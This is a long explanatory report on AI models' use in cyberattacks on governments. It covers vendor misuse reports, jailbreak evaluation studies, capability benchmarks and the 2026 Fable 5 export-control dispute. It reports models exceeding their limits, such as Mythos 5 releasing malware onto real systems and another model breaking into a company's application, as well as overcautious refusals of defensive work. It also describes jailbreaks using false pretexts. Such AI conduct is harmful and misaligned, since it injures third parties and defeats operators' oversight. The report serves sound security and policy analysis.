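Three months before it published the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of using the common method of encrypting the victims' files.

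The Japan Times (2025) reports that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, while The Hacker News (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that some exceeded $500,000. The stolen material included medical and financial records.

Claude carried out operations on the victims' networks, which is far outside what Anthropic permits, and its safeguards failed to prevent this, whatever the criminal told it. The mixture of victims suggests that the criminal attacked any organisation that held sensitive records and might pay, rather than singling out governments. A small public agency may therefore face this kind of attack even if no foreign intelligence service is interested in it.

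Anthropic called GTG-1002 an escalation from an earlier extortion campaign, which people had directed much more closely. The comparison is probably right, but two cases are weak evidence of a trend. If 100 groups misused a model every year, and the company caught 20 of them one year and 40 the next, its reports would show misuse doubling when only detection had improved.

### Espionage cases from 2026

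A Russian-speaking group, GTG-20006, carried out the most serious attack on governments in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the US and British governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, and defence and intelligence bodies.

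This group obtained email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also copied more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies, from a government technology authority in North Africa.

Claude helped at every stage, from researching targets to sorting the stolen data. When security products detected the group's malicious software, its agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Detecting a tool normally gives defenders some time, because the attackers have to replace it. Anthropic worries that automation will remove this advantage, though it says only that capable attackers can do this "at least in theory".

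Most of this help was plainly prohibited, so the safeguards did not work well enough. Anthropic's account focuses on what the group did rather than on how it got Claude to cooperate. People still made the individual targeting decisions. More generally, several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reports came from operations in which a person directed every step, so an attack can do great harm without being very autonomous.

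Attribution is harder for GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators probably in Changsha. Anthropic calls their work espionage. They targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions, and retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from one agency in Southeast Asia. Their agents also searched for unknown vulnerabilities around the clock and collected public documents on foreign militaries.

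Yet two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive security. Anthropic also found that all their hands-on break-ins were against victims within China, which is strange for a foreign espionage service. They may have worked for the state, hoped to sell to it, or been building a reputation. Anthropic shows that the documents they collected matched a state's interests, but a contractor or an ambitious student would have reason to collect the same things.

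Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable 5 or its more restricted Mythos models, and says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. All the hackers in the report used older or smaller models. This is mildly encouraging, but the public had access to Fable 5 for at most three of the nine months the report covers, and misuse that got past the safeguards might also have escaped detection.

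### Google's reports

Google can observe attackers through its Gemini models and through Mandiant, a company it owns that investigates break-ins for victims. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses evidence from both, along with the group's own research.

The report finds that attackers most often use language models as other people do, to research a subject or find out why something doesn't work. Hackers linked to China, for example, used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a network of relay computers, probably to hide where their attacks came from. A legitimate engineer might ask for much of the same code, so the hackers may not have needed a jailbreak.

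Google says other state-linked hackers tried to jailbreak Gemini by posing as security experts so that it would help them look for vulnerabilities in devices such as routers. According to Google, the invented scenarios supported the hackers' research, which implies that at least some of the attempts worked. But looking for vulnerabilities can serve defense as well as attack, so Gemini might have given some of the same help to someone who asked openly.

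The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google judges that this gave the group a larger collection of working exploits than it could practically have managed without AI.

Google also identified criminals with an exploit for a zero-day, a vulnerability the software's maker does not yet know about, and concluded that AI had helped create the exploit. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. This style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims, but Google alerted the maker and may have prevented this. Google does not believe they used Gemini and did not name another model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the criminals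 had to jailbreak one.

Google's later reports describe more automation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covers the September report, which describes attackers using AI agents to plan, build and run a large campaign to steal login details in under six hours. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that all attackers can now be assumed to use AI in some way and to have benefited from it. Defenders can reasonably assume this, but Google can't observe all attackers to confirm it.

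Google Threat Intelligence Group reports in its November edition that attackers have moved beyond basic prompting to systems of several cooperating agents. One such system compared popular software before and after a security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it against users who had not installed the update. Otto (2026) writes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion.

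Google made a narrower claim, which Otto also quotes, that attackers fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This leaves open who chose the targets and what happened to the stolen data. Google found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed, which is also how Gambit found the Mexican files. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google named no group or state. The victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, not government ones.

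Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the FBI issued an alert on 13 November about a free system of agents. The system was designed for authorised testing, but attackers had used it against government and other organisations since at least August. According to Google, suspected Chinese espionage groups are among those experimenting with such systems, and one group linked to China is building its own. These systems are fast, but they leave traces that make them easier to detect.

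Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. AI may well have contributed, but the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used it. Defenders also have to deal with many exploits that don't work. After the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them useless and probably written by AI.

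### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's reports describe more modest uses. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) discusses hackers and scammers who tried to make their existing work faster and less prone to error, and who had not built new methods around AI. OpenAI also banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. A phishing message can look like any other business email, so a model may write one without being jailbroken.

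Anthropic described GTG-1002 only a month later. Both companies could have been right about their own users, since a hacker who wanted to automate a break-in had more use for Claude Code than for a chatbot. The companies may also have looked for different things or chosen different cases to publish.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that attackers usually combine AI with more traditional tools, and sometimes use several models at different points in an operation. The full version, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has eight case studies on scams, covert influence campaigns and what it calls "virtual targeting". OpenAI files none of them under network intrusion, but a threat report that contains no break-ins is poor evidence that none happened. In the same month, Gambit announced that an attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse data from hundreds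 of Mexican government servers.

Microsoft (2026) has a much wider view of the victims, because its products serve billions of users and millions of organisations. Its *Digital Defense Report* emphasises that attackers increasingly exploit identities, systems and services that organisations already trust. But evidence from victims' computers seldom shows whether a model helped.

In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described one of the methods that GTG-20006 used to steal data and deliver malicious software, two months before Anthropic published its account. This supports Anthropic's claim that the attacks were real, but does not confirm its claims about what Claude did in them.

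| Case and source | Did attackers bypass safeguards? | Kind of help | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Anthropic | Yes, with a false pretext | Mostly prohibited | A handful of intrusions, some at government agencies |
| GTG-20006, Anthropic | Safeguards failed, by an undescribed method | Mostly prohibited | Email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records |
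| Hackers posing as experts, Google Threat Intelligence Group | They tried, apparently with some success | Dual use | Support for finding vulnerabilities |
| Relay network, Google Threat Intelligence Group | Probably not necessary | Ordinary programming | Faster development |
| Phishing accounts, OpenAI | Unclear | Ordinary writing for a prohibited purpose | Help with phishing |

The cases with the greatest reported harm involve prohibited help, which suggests that better safeguards could substantially limit serious attacks. But companies recognise prohibited help more easily, so a state group that asked only for translations and ordinary code might gain a lot from a model and never appear in a report.

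### Commercial interest and models the companies cannot see

The companies have reasons both to exaggerate these cases and to play them down. A frightening attacker makes a security product look more necessary, and Google's May report includes an invitation to book a demonstration of its threat intelligence service. Anthropic ends its account of GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities that helped the attackers also make Claude crucial for defence. But whenever a company reports a case, it also admits that its safeguards failed to stop someone, and it can leave out any case that would embarrass it too much.

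Companies' statements deserve more trust when they go against the company's interest. Anthropic had little to gain from revealing that Claude invented results or that it helped steal citizens' identity records from a government. Claims that an attack is the first of its kind deserve less trust, because a company can compare it only with the attacks it knows about. Anthropic described GTG-1002 as the first documented large-scale attack carried out largely without human intervention, and Google made its own claim to a first a year later.

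The largest gap concerns models that attackers run on their own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it, so anyone can download and use it without a company seeing the prompts or being able to close the account. The system Google described in November used both commercial and locally run models, so no provider could have seen all of its traffic.

Better safeguards could widen this gap, because an attacker whom Claude or Gemini refuses can switch to a weaker model that never refuses and disappear from the company's records. The switch would often help the intended victims, since the weaker model may not be able to carry out the attack. But if a company reports fewer state-linked hackers, its records alone cannot show whether its safeguards stopped them, they moved to models on their own machines, or they became better at hiding.

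## How much a jailbroken model adds to an attacker's abilities

Because attackers can switch to open-weight models, the importance of a jailbreak depends on its uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the jailbroken model than with the best other tools. To measure uplift, researchers would have the same attacker try the same task with each.

Suppose a beginner with a jailbroken model gets into a practice network in 30% of attempts. If the beginner would succeed in 25% of attempts using free tools instead, the model's uplift is 5 percentage points, but if that rate is only 2%, the uplift is 28 points. The model might give the same prohibited answers in both cases, so the answers alone aren't evidence of uplift.

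For many tasks, the best alternative to a jailbroken commercial model is now an open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports on a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comparison of models on 70 short security tasks. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched commercial models released four to five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. On tasks like these, jailbreaking the newest commercial model gives an attacker roughly the abilities that a free open-weight model will provide a few months later.

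The institute warns that the gap may not stay this small. Its comparison does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the large recent improvements in GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. The gap was also wider when the institute tested models on long attacks against simulated networks.

### A simulated attack on a company network

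The institute built one of these simulations, called The Last Ones, to resemble a company's network, with about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

With only ten attempts each, luck could explain some of this difference. If the models were equally able, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. But Sol also scored higher on the institute's expert-level exercises (95% against 85%), so a real improvement is the more likely explanation.

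A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase its chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each one right 95.1% of the time to finish 20% of its attempts, and 98.9% of the time to finish 70%.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on this simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from November 2025. Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete the attack, so Opus 4.5 had not completed it. An attacker who had only GLM-5.2 would therefore probably have failed where GPT-5.6 Sol usually succeeded. This is some of the best public evidence that a jailbroken commercial model could substantially increase an attacker's abilities. But the institute didn't compare attackers using the different models, and developers have since released better open-weight models.

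### What the absence of defenders changes

AISI says that its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model is not penalized for setting off an alert. A real security team might disconnect a computer or cancel a stolen password partway through an attack.

If defenders had an independent 1% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, a model that would otherwise succeed 70% of the time would succeed about 51% of the time. With a 5% chance per step, it would succeed about 14% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much a result of 7 out of 10 depends on there being no active defenders.

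The institute has another simulated network with some ordinary protections, including antivirus software on every computer. OpenAI reports that neither model completed it, though Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in one. The protections may be why neither model finished, but the two networks also differ in other ways, and the institute considers them similarly difficult overall.

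The institute judged from these results that Sol could attack at least a small company network with weak security, little monitoring and slow responses, if someone had already given it access to the network and told it to attack. The institute stressed that real company networks are larger and more complicated. A well-defended ministry would be a much harder target than the simulation.

Some government agencies, however, may resemble the simulation fairly closely. The operator in the Mexican breach was active for about seven weeks, and the agencies' own defences did not uncover the attack. For an agency like that, a test without defenders might not overstate the danger by much.

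There is less evidence about operational technology. According to Digital Watch, no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system by spring 2026, when the institute tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI's summary of the institute's later work on GPT-5.6 does not mention that simulation, so the result may be out of date.

Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems by accident, which gives some idea of how well these skills carry over from simulations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository because it treated its environment as a simulation. The software ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company, where it obtained credentials. When a different model, used for internal research at Anthropic, could not reach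 its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

The skills clearly carry over. One success among 9,000 targets suggests that a model can find a weak system somewhere, but it is weaker evidence that the model can break into a particular ministry. Small public bodies with exposed systems are still at risk, because a criminal who will accept any victim can attack whichever weak system the model finds.

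### GPT-6 Astra and the Mythos models

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, its highest category for hacking ability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into complete attacks, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not done. OpenAI found that Sol struggled mainly with judgement, such as deciding which of many possible flaws to pursue. A human expert could have supplied some of that judgement, so tests of a model working alone may understate what a skilled attacker could do with it.

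Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the benchmark's older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer vulnerabilities. Astra scored 39% on this test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new vulnerabilities were harder, not because Astra had remembered the old ones. Astra still did far better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

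An outside test also found a large improvement. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tests them with challenges on real software and devices. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). In Irregular's earlier tests for the GPT-5.6 system card, Sol had solved 19 of 197 (about 10%). The challenges or the conditions had probably changed, so Astra's score is comparable only with Sol's newer score.

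OpenAI tested Astra on exploits under trusted access, without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. The results are therefore a rough guide to what a jailbroken model could do if the jailbreak didn't reduce its abilities.

The Mythos models improved quickly too. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol then did better than Claude Mythos 5 on the 32-step attack. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners, but within weeks the public could use a model at least as good at this task, and only that model's safeguards limited its use in attacks.

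### Senator Warner's statement about classified systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it took hours instead of weeks. Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command.

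Many people online wrongly took this to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing a controlled exercise in which the NSA used Mythos to probe its own networks. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, confirmed the quote but said that people on social media had taken it out of context.

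Warner's statement may be too strong even as an account of a test. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official did not say that Mythos had failed to break in later, so Warner may have been wrong only about how long the break-ins took.

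The hearing does little to settle the matter. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the official page for the hearing, has no transcript. It lists four witnesses, from an industry association and three policy institutes. None of them represented the NSA or Anthropic, so they were unlikely to know the details of the test. Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him in private, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

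Reports also disagree about which systems Warner meant. *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* (Tom's Hardware) describes them as the NSA's own, while the Associated Press refers more broadly to sensitive government systems. "Almost all" is hard to interpret because nobody has said how many systems the testers tried.

IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) also distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them, and treats the story as a reason to isolate and monitor old systems better while organisations plan to replace them. This advice is sensible whether or not Warner's description was accurate.

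In a letter that month opposing government restrictions on Anthropic's models, more than 100 security experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were not answering Warner, and many wanted to keep using such models in their work. But if they were right, an attacker could get much of the same help elsewhere, and jailbreaking Mythos would add less to the attacker's abilities than Warner's statement suggests.

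The statement is also weak evidence of uplift because classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so the testers presumably gave Mythos access that an outside attacker would lack. Nobody has published what the NSA's own specialists could have found in the same time with their ordinary tools. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* describes a trial on Microsoft products, but officials did not say whether the NSA already knew about the flaws that Mythos found.

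### How graders decide that a jailbreak worked

Capability tests show what a model can do when it does not refuse. Studies of jailbreaks usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that worked. Many early rates were too high because researchers counted answers that were useless to an attacker as successes. Some counted any answer that lacked a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Others had a second language model grade the answers, and that model often accepted answers that only looked harmful.

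In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how large the error can be. They combined 60 harmful questions with 11 jailbreak methods, gave the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, and discarded the explicit refusals. They then labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand, counting an answer as a success only if the model had understood the question and answered it completely.

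The published percentages imply that 73 of the 330 answers, or 22%, met this standard. Counting every answer without a refusal as a success would have overstated the number of successes more than fourfold. One existing grader accepted about 305 of the answers, but only 72 of those were real successes. Another missed about three-quarters of the real successes.

JailMeter is a grader that removes text irrelevant to the harmful question from a model's answer, then judges what is left. It agreed with human labels 97% of the time. This is a very good result, but JailMeter's developers also chose the definition of success, and all the answers came from a single model. They then used a smaller version of the grader to re-test 11 jailbreaking methods on 12 models. Some methods did much worse than their inventors had reported, often because they had changed the question so much that the model answered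 a different one.

A complete answer can also be wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a grader that splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each and checks whether their order makes sense. They applied it to 245 multi-step answers that four earlier benchmarks had counted as successes, and it rejected 58 (about 24%). The share rejected ranged from none of the 77 answers in one benchmark to 26 of the 51 in another.

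These rejections don't prove that the other graders were wrong, since the new grader also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues also tested it on 154 answers in which models appeared to comply but deliberately gave false information. It accepted 42% of them, while five other graders accepted between 57% and 96%. Even the corrected success rates may therefore be too high.

Researchers can often check whether a jailbroken model's exploit works by running it against a copy of the vulnerable software. This is more reliable than searching the web, which might not confirm a correct exploit if nobody has written about the flaw. If the exploit fails, that is only limited reassurance, because a better model might write one that works.

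### Whether a jailbreak makes a model worse

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) with harmless questions whose answers are easy to check. According to Huang and colleagues, Nikolić's team made models refuse questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them and checked their answers. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy on mathematics fell by as much as 92%. An attacker whose model lost that much ability would often do better with a weaker model that never refuses.

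Some newer jailbreaks hardly weaken the model. For example, OpenAI's automated search found one that barely lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success on CyberGym. Huang and colleagues also question whether mathematics and biology questions are a good substitute for real malicious requests.

The two findings are compatible, because 92% was the largest loss that Nikolić and colleagues found, while OpenAI picked the most effective jailbreak from a huge search. A jailbreak that leaves the task unchanged should also cause a smaller loss than one that distorts it. Huang and colleagues found that small models often lose track of complicated jailbreak instructions that larger models can follow, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

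Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but an attacker can choose between them. Someone who copies the first jailbreak they find online may get poor answers, while someone who tries several and keeps the best will lose much less quality. The drop in quality therefore gives some protection against casual misuse but not much against a patient group.

### CyberDualEval

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested both what models refuse to do and what they can do. It gave seven commercial models and three open-weight ones three requests about each of 430 known vulnerabilities, for a total of 1,290 requests. The models were asked to explain a flaw in the code, produce a small demonstration that the reported flaw was real, and write an exploit that achieved something harmful.

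Demonstrations are the hardest requests to classify because some only crash a program while others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that left an attacker less work to do. Saebo and colleagues counted demonstrations rated 1 or 2 as safe, along with all explanations, and everything else as risky. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, but agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

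Five of the seven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every risky request. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests, including every safe demonstration. Astra came closest to the ideal but scored slightly worse than a crude rule of explaining every flaw and refusing everything else. The models distinguished between types of request but showed little sign of recognising which demonstrations were dangerous.

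The other two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, completed 21.6% and 41.4% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. The open-weight models almost never refused and completed 59% to 64%. Even a jailbroken model that completed all of these requests would therefore exceed the completion rate of a free open-weight model by at most about 41 percentage points.

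This limit applies only to known vulnerabilities in a laboratory. Each model had one try at each request, and the researchers could check only some of the results. A jailbroken commercial model may help an attacker more with unknown flaws or long attacks, as the institute's simulation suggests. But many government agencies run old software with known vulnerabilities, and safeguards on commercial models protect these agencies less if a free model can already exploit those flaws.

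Defenders rely on open-weight models too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Commercial agents refused to help with some of the defensive work, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models to finish it.

The effect of stating a purpose for the request varied by model. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues added explanations to the requests, such as a claim to be doing authorised testing. Three of the five models barely changed, and one refused more of the safe requests. The fifth correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without an explanation, but as few as 20.8% when given one.

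Counting refusals alone would have missed some failures, because in 12 cases a model refused only after leaving a working demonstration or exploit in its files. Newer models generally stopped sooner, and nearly all of Astra's refusals were immediate.

Saebo and colleagues also came close to testing uplift directly, using AI models in place of human attackers. They had two open-weight models try to write exploits with and without a working demonstration of the flaw.

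| Demonstration | Model | Exploits without it | Exploits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous but incomplete (rated 3) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Dangerous but incomplete (rated 3) | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Nearly a finished attack (rated 4) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Nearly a finished attack (rated 4) | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

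Taken together, the demonstrations raised the success rate from about 60% to 85%. That is a real benefit, but someone who saw only the 85% would greatly overestimate it. An attacker might gain about this much on similar tasks by jailbreaking a commercial model to get such a demonstration and then giving it to an open-weight model.

### Studies of people

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study in which people attack a realistic network, some with a jailbroken model and others with the best alternatives. The GPT-5.6 system card refers to earlier laboratory studies of how much models help people with biology, but its cybersecurity results all come from tests of models. Saebo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that engineers with no security background obtained working exploits overnight with Mythos Preview. This suggests that a beginner could gain a great deal, but no comparable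 engineers tried the same work without the model.

Such a study would cost far more than testing a model ten times. Researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 20% to 50%. If each person worked for 20 hours, the time the institute estimates an expert would need for its simulated attack, participants would work about 1,600 hours in total.

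The choice of comparison group would matter as much as the number of participants. A group with only a search engine would overstate the jailbroken model's usefulness, because a real attacker could download an open-weight model. The researchers would also need to test beginners and experts separately. A beginner might gain most from a model that can finish an attack alone, while an expert might gain more from one that searches thousands of systems and leaves the difficult decisions to the expert.

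## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government had to decide how dangerous a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was without a good measure of how much it would help an attacker. Officials considered it serious enough to bar every foreign national from using the model. Anthropic thought the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

### From release to suspension

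Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its trusted partners on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, shared the finding with the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued his company's case in a series of tense calls, but the officials felt Amazon had given them proof of a national security problem.

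At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone within hours, when Fable 5 had been public for three days.

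On 26 June, the commerce secretary relaxed the order by exempting certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

The order covered Mythos 5, and its users lost access for two weeks, even though Amazon's researchers had bypassed only Fable 5's safeguards. Those users were selected defenders who already had much of the help that Fable 5 withholds, so they had little need for a jailbreak.

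### What the two sides disagreed about

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Bracy writes that a senior official told Politico the government had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort".

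Anthropic replied on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, and said the vulnerabilities in it were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

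The statement doesn't mention a request to withdraw the model, so it doesn't confirm or deny Sacks's account. If officials wanted a fix within hours, Anthropic probably couldn't have trained and tested a new classifier in time. It could instead have blocked nearly all security work for a few days or voluntarily taken Fable 5 offline. Whether its refusal was reasonable depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

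Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's results with weaker models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. The first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest.

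This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report provided little uplift, but weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could have produced. A very capable model might find only easy flaws in one program and much harder ones in another, and Anthropic does not describe testing the technique on flaws that weaker models miss. The company says the technique exposed no abilities unique to the Mythos models, but outsiders cannot verify this.

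The officials may have been thinking about what someone could eventually do with the jailbreak, while Anthropic was judging what the researchers had obtained. The two sides may also have disagreed about the facts. Mayer Brown cites public reports that the government had heard about previously unknown vulnerabilities and working exploits, whereas Anthropic described known, minor flaws.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, was one outsider who read the research and sided with Anthropic. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote, according to Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*. She called it defensive prompting that gave defenders abilities they need. Her opinion deserves weight because she works in the field and read the paper, though Anthropic had shown it to her. An Amazon spokesperson told Ma that the company does not share details of its security discussions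 with governments.

Moussouris was probably right about the danger but wrong to say that this was not a jailbreak. Anthropic had meant to block this behaviour as part of its safety margin, so getting past the block was a minor jailbreak.

More worrying evidence about Fable 5 was already public. Anthropic had reported in its system card that the UK AI Security Institute got the model to answer questions about exploiting vulnerabilities and take some malicious steps. Yet Anthropic wrote on 12 June that nobody had disclosed to it a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless Anthropic judged that the institute had obtained nothing other models wouldn't provide.

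Anthropic also argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt. This is probably true, since testers keep finding such jailbreaks in every developer's models. But the government could answer that a narrow jailbreak matters more when the model behind the safeguards is more dangerous. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

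Some people suspected that the new order was really motivated by hostility towards Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts are also consistent with a sincere belief that Anthropic's newest model was unusually dangerous.

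The order also hurt defenders. The security experts who signed the open letter against the restrictions argued that taking the strongest models away from defenders without a good reason was dangerous, because Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. Their argument is strongest for Mythos 5, whose users were defending systems.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but Anthropic did not publish how many.

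But Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, and it is one of the other models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had said that those models needed no bypass to do so. Someone who repeated the Amazon researchers' work might therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, the weaker model. The repair could still be useful if it stops people from using the technique to find flaws that only Fable 5 can find, but Anthropic says the technique never exposed that ability.

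The Commerce Department, which issued the order, also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of both the original and the repaired safeguards. If they did think highly of the original ones, the emergency is harder to understand. But we have only Anthropic's summary of their opinion, which leaves out whether they formed it before or after the order.

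### The export-control order and its legality

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information to foreigners. The Commerce Department normally imposes these controls by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

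The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the order unprecedented and urged the department to explain the threat. By the end of the month, Mayer Brown had identified two grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licences when foreign military intelligence services might obtain an item.

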